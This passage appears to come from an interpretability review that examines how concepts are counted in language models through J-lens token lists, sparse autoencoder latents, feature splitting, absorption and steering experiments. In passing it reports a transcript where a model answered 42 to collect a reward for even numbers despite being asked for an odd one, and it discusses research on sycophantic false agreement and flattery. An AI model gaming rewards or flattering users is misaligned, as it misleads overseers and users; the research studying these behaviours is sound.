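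They applied k-means to the concepts' text embeddings and used the silhouette score to set the number of clusters at 120. One cluster contained "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". Another contained "staring", "gazing" and "observing". For each class of images, they took the 25 most active concepts and counted how many clusters these came from. The median across classes was 16.

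GRACE includes a calibration step, in which a small network reduces the weight of concepts irrelevant to the image. Without it, synonyms tend to score highly together, and a list of 25 concepts covered a median of only 9 topic clusters, compared with 16 when the step was included.

Peirone and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of less redundancy, which is plausible, but irrelevant concepts would also raise it. If all 120 clusters were the same size, 25 concepts chosen at random would fall into about 23 of them. A list with 16 clusters could therefore be more varied than one with 9, or it could be noisier. For example, the most active concepts for rickshaws included "tokyo" and "flower delivery" along with "bike". The cluster count would need to be combined with a check that each cluster is relevant to the image.

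The count also depends on the number of clusters. With fewer, broader clusters, "kitchen" and "glass window" might count as one topic. The same calculation would be easy to apply to a J-lens list but would have the same problem. After "shark", the words "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" could fall into one cluster about the sea or into separate clusters for animals, movement, vehicles and places.

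Peirone and colleagues also measured redundancy in a vocabulary of 2,139 concepts for videos, without using clusters. They counted the dimensions needed to capture a given share of the vocabulary's variance and kept that many concepts, which was 343 for 90% of the variance and 79 for 50%. They then used each set of concepts to score how similar pairs of videos were. The rank correlation between these scores and human ratings was 0.56 with the full vocabulary, 0.51 with 343 concepts and 0.42 with 79. Most of the vocabulary is therefore redundant for this task, but the smaller sets lose some distinctions that people make.

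### Separating the ideas in a neuron's list

Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding also gives a list of tokens. If the neuron is polysemantic, the list mixes several ideas. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) found that taking the top tokens as the first idea, removing them, and taking the next ones as the second did no better than chance.

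The ROTATE method relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If one token in 100 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98, and if ten in 100 do, it is about 8. Neurons that earlier research had linked to a single concept tended to have unusually high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

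ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a nearby vector v whose token scores have high kurtosis. It maximizes

λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between a sharply peaked list and staying close to the original neuron. The result is a vocabulary channel, a direction whose list should contain one idea. ROTATE then hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, so that the next channel has to rely on other tokens.

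Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel, and another step produced texts that did and did not match the description. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the matching texts. The pass rate for channels was 46% to 71%, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for the SAE latents whose directions were closest to the neuron's weights and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

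This method separates ideas better than the alternatives, but it doesn't count them, because the researchers fixed the number of channels in advance by running 50 rounds for each weight vector. NeuronScope, which splits a neuron's description into separate conditions, found only about five ideas per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Hiding tokens prevents exact repeats, but a later channel could still contain synonyms of tokens in an earlier one. Searching for high kurtosis may also favour ideas with only a few tokens, such as a name, over broad categories such as animals.

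### Lists that are hard to interpret

Gurnee and colleagues report that the lists at some positions make no sense to a reader, even in the useful layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognize. They also haven't measured how often this happens, so it is unclear how many ideas a count of readable tokens would miss.

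Token lists are also a poor guide to most SAE latents. Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis to find latents whose directions align with a few J-lens vectors. After they excluded latents that just promote the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary qualified in any layer. Many of the others relate to grammar or formatting. One fires on the first digit of a page range in a citation, and its top tokens have nothing to do with page numbers. A count based on token lists would leave out most of these latents or give them misleading labels.

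The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, also adds noise. ROTATE has to hide "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data, because their extreme vectors would otherwise attract the search. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three open models, the top J-lens tokens for simple sentences mixed tokenizer noise with grammatical terms such as "noun", "pronoun" and "verb".

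Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens lists to an automated investigator and told it to treat each list as an unordered set, look for families of related words, and trust an idea more if it appeared in several layers or at neighbouring positions. The investigator used the lists to judge 18 claims about a model's reasoning in six transcripts. In four of them, it did about as well as an investigator that received written descriptions of the activations.

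The investigator that read the token lists did much worse on a transcript in which the model knew that even numbers earned a reward and answered 42 when asked for an odd number. The lists included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the investigator judged this evidence too weak to conclude that the model suspected a test. The benchmark took its correct answers from the written descriptions, so it favoured the investigator that received those descriptions.

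### Who did what to whom

A count of the ideas in a list also ignores how they relate to each other. In an example from Dawlah and colleagues, the concepts are a model, a user, planning and deceiving. The list and the count would probably be similar whether the model was planning to deceive the user or the user was planning to deceive the model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-space contains this information about roles.

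Dawlah and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor". They varied the roles, word order and grammatical construction, which gave 2,400 sentences per model. They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence to predict whether a given person performed or received the action. To isolate J-space, they reconstructed each activation from 16 J-lens vectors. The random subspace in the table has the same number of dimensions.

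| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activation without its J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The J-space part did worse than the random subspace in every model, and more flexible probes did not change that. So the models have information about roles that is almost absent from the part of the activation that a token list describes.

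The full activation scored high only on pairs of people the probe had seen in training. On new pairs, probes at the end of the sentence did worse than guessing, even with the full activation, and probes at the person's own token reached 59% to 64% with the full activation and 51% to 52% with the J-space part. Any representation of roles that works for all pairs of people is therefore much weaker than the table suggests, although J-space still shows almost no sign of it.

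Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's token. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 99% to 74%. The model still matched people to cues about their professions 92% of the time, so the damage was mostly specific to roles. The removal caused no such damage in Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, both abilities declined, so the result is hard to interpret. J-lens directions can contribute to how a model assigns roles even if their token lists don't reveal the roles.

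In a third test, the researchers pushed activations along a direction fitted to the difference between roles. In two of the models, this changed which person the model named, but it affected the distinction between the two roles no more than control directions did. This result is weak evidence, because the edits may have been too small. As a check, they tried to replace "doctor" with "nurse" in the activations, and the effect fell far short of their minimum in all three models.

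## Testing whether related directions do the same work

Researchers can group two directions because the angle between them is small, their descriptions match or their token lists are similar, but none of these shows that the directions have the same effect in the model. To test that, researchers change one direction at a time and measure which behaviours change. They may then split a group that looked like one concept or merge directions that looked different, which changes the number of concepts they count.

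### One direction, several behaviours

The usual intervention is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix, with a row for each direction and a column for each behaviour. Each entry measures how fast a behaviour changes as the steering gets stronger. An invented example, in percentage points per unit of strength:

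| Steer along | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction A | +20 | +1 |
| Direction B | +2 | +15 |

This pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation, is evidence that A and B do different work. The first row alone would be weak evidence, because a single mechanism could drive both behaviours if behaviour 2 were harder to change, but the second row rules out that explanation.

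A value near zero means little if the prompts gave the behaviour no chance to change. For example, steering will appear to have no effect on praise if none of the prompts calls for praise.

Dissociations are often partial, and they can weaken as the intervention gets stronger. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared rotating activations with changing their length. Rotation damaged next-word prediction far more overall, but changing the length damaged subject–verb agreement more, lowering accuracy by 20.4% compared with 1.6% for rotation. Doubling the size of both changes raised these losses to 33.5% and 12.4%, so the ratio fell from about 13 to less than 3.

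### Sycophancy as several directions

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is a single behaviour inside the model. They compared false agreement (such as accepting a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 when the model can give the correct answer), genuine agreement with correct claims, and exaggerated praise, computing a difference-of-means direction for each.

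In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. They moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of them stayed below 0.2. The table shows the effects of steering in three models. The first number is the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, and the second is the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours.

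| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These results are better evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other. If one mechanism drove both kinds of agreement, strengthening false agreement should also have raised genuine agreement, and weakening genuine agreement should also have lowered false agreement. But before steering, the model already accepted every correct claim and almost no false ones, which left almost no room for either change. The experiment therefore could not have detected the most obvious signs of a shared mechanism.

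Steering had more room to change the model's behaviour on a harder set of questions, where the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering along the false-agreement direction changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. For the genuine-agreement direction, the ratio was 2.9, just under the 3 that Vennemeyer and colleagues had required in the controlled tests. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief, the false-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. The two kinds of agreement are probably separable, though less cleanly than the table suggests.

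Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a single direction for all agreement. The test presented both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. A model that agrees with both sides is following the user. Steering towards disagreement reduced this kind of agreement by 89%, and agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Both rates of agreement had started above 93%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in clearly different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both.

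Buchan's result shows that a model can represent two things differently while a particular direction affects both. It doesn't contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, because Buchan did not steer along a separate direction for each kind. Testing only false facts would have hidden the side effect, since the model agreed with those less than 6% of the time to begin with.

Flattery may also include implicit affirmation, such as accepting a user's framing. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that implicit affirmation reflects the same tendency as open praise and is mainly less explicit. The steering results can't settle this because none of the three directions above covers implicit affirmation.

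### When angles and effects disagree

Directions can be close together and still have different effects. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) derived one direction for each of two types of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Speech in Broca's aphasia is fragmented, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on transcripts of people with that type and on transcripts of speakers without aphasia. The median cosine between the two directions was 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the model and the task. Some researchers treat latents as redundant above a cosine of 0.7, and that cut-off would merge these two directions.

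The researchers then steered seven models on prompts they had not used to choose the layer or strength. Two experts labelled the answers, and an answer counted if either expert recognized the type:

| Steered towards | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This is a double dissociation between two nearly parallel directions. If two vectors of length one have cosine c, a share (1 + c)/2 of each one's squared length lies along their average. At a cosine of 0.85, that share is 92.5%, and the remaining 7.5% can determine the type of error. After the researchers removed the general aphasia direction from both, the remainders had median cosines between −0.65 and −0.41.

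The researchers also switched off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, but this did not separate the types. They chose sets of heads that produced one type of aphasia on a particular story or task. On new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the targeted type, although the models' language was generally worse. A failure to separate the types can therefore be due to the intervention.

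Directions separated by large angles can also have similar effects, as in a comparison of languages by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They computed an Assistant direction for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using the difference between the model's mean activations for its normal answers and for its answers in roles such as an alien or a soldier. The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

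Sampling noise explains little of this. Two independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If both languages had the same true direction and the errors were independent, the expected cosine between English and Swahili would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. Languages with more text on the web tended to be closer to English, although Chinese had a cosine of only 0.62. Poorer translations may explain some of the pattern, because a language model translated the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

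The directions still seem to have similar content. When Yoo and colleagues approximated each one with J-lens vectors, the first vector chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. In a steering test in nine languages, the effects of a language's own direction and the English one on the rate of harmful answers differed by only about two percentage points. These results make one Assistant concept with variants more plausible than 31 separate concepts, but the steering test covered only one kind of behaviour, and the directions might differ more in their effects on others.

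### The reportable part of a concept vector

Intervention tests can also show whether the parts of a single vector have different effects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

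They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another item, such as soccer with rugby, changing only one part of the vectors at a time. All changes were the same size.

| Swap along | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
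| Remainder | 5% |

When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, the remainder's effect fell to zero. The remainder had influenced the answer only because later layers could use it to bring the concept back into J-space.

Part of J-space's advantage in this test is built in, because J-lens vectors are defined by their influence on the model's output. A second experiment is less affected by this because it used concepts that never appeared in the output. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider without naming it. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the hidden concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

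Scaling the changes to equal size also affects the comparison. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and the remainder has 93.5%, so the scaling enlarges the J-space part about 3.8 times more than the remainder. The percentages in the table therefore compare the parts at equal strength, not at the strengths they have in ordinary use. The results with fixed coordinates are better evidence that the remainder's influence on these answers passes through J-space.

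The vector counts as one concept if we group its parts by the idea they carry information about. Both parts carry information about the same idea, since the remainder alone can sometimes lead the model to the right concept. If we group by function instead, there are at least two parts, and the remainder may contain several more because it is whatever 16 J-lens vectors leave out.

Another experiment suggests what information outside the J-lens vectors might do. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A double dissociation would also require a change to the rest of the activation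 that altered the continuation but not the answer about which language the passage was in.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

SAE latents can divide a concept similarly, with one responding to a word and another making the model write it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder direction.

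For the input score, they took the token on which the latent fires most strongly in each of up to 100 passages, and calculated the share of these tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and measured whether a token on the list became a likely next word:

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = p × (1 − r/V)

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. When that token ranks near the top of the vocabulary, r/V is tiny, so P is almost equal to p.

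They scored 100 random latents per layer, or 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. Most scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. About 60% of latents had an output score below 0.01.

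One early latent fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A later latent with "hair" at the top of its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering produced fluent sentences about hair.

Even a latent with two high scores may detect one word and produce another. One such latent had "contact" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it produced "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

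Grouping latents by topic would combine detectors and producers of the same word, which is reasonable for counting topics but misleading for choosing a latent to steer with. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. But a latent with low scores may still have a role, because both scores depend on the token list. A latent whose list is uninformative, like the earlier one for page ranges in citations, would probably score low on both.

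### Strong interventions and shared side effects

An intervention is evidence about how a model normally works only if it produces activations that could plausibly occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push activations outside their normal range, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Such activations can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use and still produce the result the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that these two cases are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

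Very strong steering also makes the text less coherent. In Buchan's experiment, more than 88% of responses were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at strength 4. Any behaviour that requires coherent text will then become rarer, whatever the direction represents.

Random directions are a useful control in these tests. In the aphasia study, removing the matching aphasia direction from models with switched-off heads ended the targeted type of speech in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51. Nearly all the answers after removing the matching direction were also scrambled text, not normal speech, so the result is not strong evidence for the direction's role.

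The method used can also change the side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) used two methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B against one type of hallucination, or made-up content. One method's vector also reduced a second type of hallucination, while the other's made it worse. A side effect may therefore come from the particular vector rather than the concept it is meant to represent.

Overlapping directions also share side effects simply because they overlap. If two directions have a cosine of 0.85, adding 4 units of one also adds 3.4 units along the other. Researchers can remove the overlap before steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this in one test, and the steering remained selective.

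Removing the overlap does not always remove the side effect. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees. The model expressed neither preference after this training. When the researchers steered it towards owls, it named acacias as its favourite tree in 60% of answers at the most effective layer and strength. After they removed the acacia direction from the owl vector, the highest rate was 70%. Steering towards owls had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. Owls and acacia trees are different concepts, so a shared side effect is not enough reason to merge two directions.

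## Why the number of latents is not the number of concepts

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, so the number of latents is a poor measure even of how many concepts the SAE has found. The number can be too high or too low, because one concept can take up many latents, share a latent with other concepts, or have no latent at all.

### Millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it fired on none of 10 million sample tokens.

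| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Latents that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

In test runs, the dictionary size that gave the lowest training loss grew with the amount of compute used. A researcher with more compute would therefore choose a larger dictionary for the same model.

The number of dead latents also depends on the test. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million, so some "dead" latents may only be rare. Barez and colleagues give a firing rate below 0.01% as an example cut-off, which would probably exclude the latents for most named people and places.

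Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each one fired on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed, but "mid-20th century physicists" alone would not have been specific enough.

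Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that fired. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. They infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion latents that fire.

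A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A concept could also lack a latent because it was rare in Claude's training text or in the SAEs'. It is unclear which matters, because the two sets of text were very similar.

### Splitting

The smallest of the three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it increases the number of latents without adding a new topic. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so some of the growth came from new concepts.

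Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting using the first letter of a word, which has a definite answer. They trained a probe to detect whether a word starts with a given letter using only one latent, then allowed it two, three and so on. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, "L" was split between a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital. A second latent made almost no difference for "N". Splits were more common in SAEs that allowed fewer latents to fire.

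The cut-off of 0.03 was a judgement based on examples, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Cao and colleagues use the same cut-off but also require a latent to reach an F1 of 0.4 before they count it as representing a letter.

Splitting a latent can be an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that separates into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But splitting can also remove a concept from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for periods, commas and question marks. The dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, which is represented only by a component that the three decoder directions share.

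### Absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not fire on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that looked like a detector for words starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word, and a latent for the word "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent also supplied the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but removing only the part orthogonal to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

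Sparsity explains why this happens. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length one. Whenever f₂ is present, f₁ is too. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with these weights, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Fires on "short" at | Fires on other "s" words at |
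|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 − δ | 1 |
| "Short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 1 | 0 |

On "short", the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂, which is exact for every δ. The total firing is 2 − δ, so the average sparsity penalty is proportional to

p₁₁ × (2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only f₁ is. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, full absorption lowers this from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in accuracy. The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one. If its length had to stay at one, the total firing on "short" would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, so absorption would still pay.

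Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rate they report is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the general latent still fires weakly, which happened often in their small artificial examples. It also leaves out cases where no single other latent has by far the largest effect on the spelling.

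Absorption makes it unclear how many latents belong to a concept. Someone reading labels would find one latent for "starts with S", but many latents for individual words may carry part of the same information. Grouping by co-activation wouldn't reveal that these latents are related, because the general latent and a latent that absorbs it rarely fire on the same word.

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption with a Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionaries are nested. In a standard SAE with 300 latents, trained on a model of children's stories, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. If the broader latent did not fire on "Lily", this reconstruction would have an error,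 because the smaller dictionary has no separate "Lily" latent. The design substantially reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B but made reconstructions slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it does not fully solve the problem.

### Mixing in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but creates a different distortion, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, each latent picks up pieces of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

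Suppose legal language occurs on 25% of tokens, and a fifth of those tokens are about contracts. Suppose also that the two features have directions at right angles and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along the legal direction, it leaves out the contract feature on 5% of tokens, which gives an average squared error of 0.050. If it tilts slightly, with 0.24 units of the contract direction for each unit of the legal direction, the error falls to 0.038. The tilt adds a small error on other legal text but reduces the error on contract text. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, the latent included about a quarter of the second feature.

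The sparsity penalty causes the merging of concepts that always occur together, described at the start. Reconstruction error causes hedging, which requires only a partial correlation between features. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when two features merely tend to occur together, but not when one always implies the other. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, which has no latent of its own.

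Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers measured hedging by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and training it further. They also gave the original SAE the same extra training without new latents. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new latents came to represent, their decoder directions should have moved more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

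One added latent responded to code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the added latent's direction had responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which such code uses. The old latent had therefore represented part of a concept that did not yet have its own latent.

Changing the size of a dictionary therefore trades one distortion for the other. The same trade-off occurs within a Matryoshka SAE, because its inner dictionaries are small and mix features. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two distortions by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training. In an artificial example with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary almost cancelled both distortions. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both a standard SAE and an equally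 weighted Matryoshka SAE. But some of each distortion remained, because a single set of weights cannot balance every latent.

### Duplicates

A dictionary can also contain the same direction more than once. The standard sparsity penalty does little to prevent exact copies, because the penalty is the same for two copies that each fire at 1 as for one latent that fires at 2.

Pairs of working latents with almost identical directions seem to be rare in language models. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found few latents in one Gemma-2-2B dictionary with a neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.97. Every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never activated over a sample of more than 250 million tokens. In an older image model, however, a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour, possibly because of duplication.

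Less obvious duplicates add nearly the same direction in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. The "Tuesday" latent split into four parts earlier would be an example. In a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, they found one latent that fires after "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two latents' decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. One latent fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

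Zhang and Wang then added each direction to activations where neither latent was firing. Both additions made the word "aim" more likely in most of the 18 prompts, and their effects on the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. By this test the two latents have the same function, although a person reading their top passages would probably label them differently.

Barez and colleagues suggest using co-activation as further evidence of duplication, since copies tend to fire together. That would miss sharded latents. Zhang and Wang found that in 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with one being general and the other more specific.

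### No dictionary size is the right one

Ideally, a dictionary of some size would contain every feature exactly once. Researchers call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no entry breaks down into simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether dictionaries are complete and atomic by comparing ones of different sizes.

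To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a larger one. If adding a latent reduced the reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it increased the error, the smaller dictionary already covered that content, so the reconstruction now included it twice. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so the researchers used 0.7 as the cut-off for classifying latents as new.

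Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with a dictionary half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary had been missing something specific to the text where this latent fired. Its squared error was 3.29 there and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger dictionary.

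The other 879 latents covered roughly the same content as the smaller dictionary's 768. If each of those 768 stood for one concept and each new latent for another, the larger dictionary would contain 1,425 concepts, not 1,536. The result depends on the cut-off and the dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues cite a lower figure for the same line of research, where only a third of latents were new after the dictionary doubled in size.

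The researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of 49,152 latents as a combination of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein combined entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital "E". A latent for rugby combined entries for sports, Ireland and words starting with "R". The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

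The decompositions are informative, but they explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some components are also odd, such as Californian cities in the decomposition of the Android operating system. A decomposition also does not prove that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. Models can give related concepts overlapping directions because the concepts occur together, as in the word experiment by Prieto and colleagues. A meta-SAE would represent that overlap as a shared component.

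These results are consistent with the stability that Peng and colleagues found across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary can keep many directions while adding others and combining some of the old ones. The canonical-units study recommends trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. It tested only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and it leaves open whether another method could find canonical units.

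### When extra latents go to concepts already found

A larger dictionary may spend most of its extra latents on concepts that already have some. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, models this as a problem of allocation. Suppose an SAE has N latents and gives nᵢ of them to feature i. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy subspaces at right angles, the average loss is

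Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

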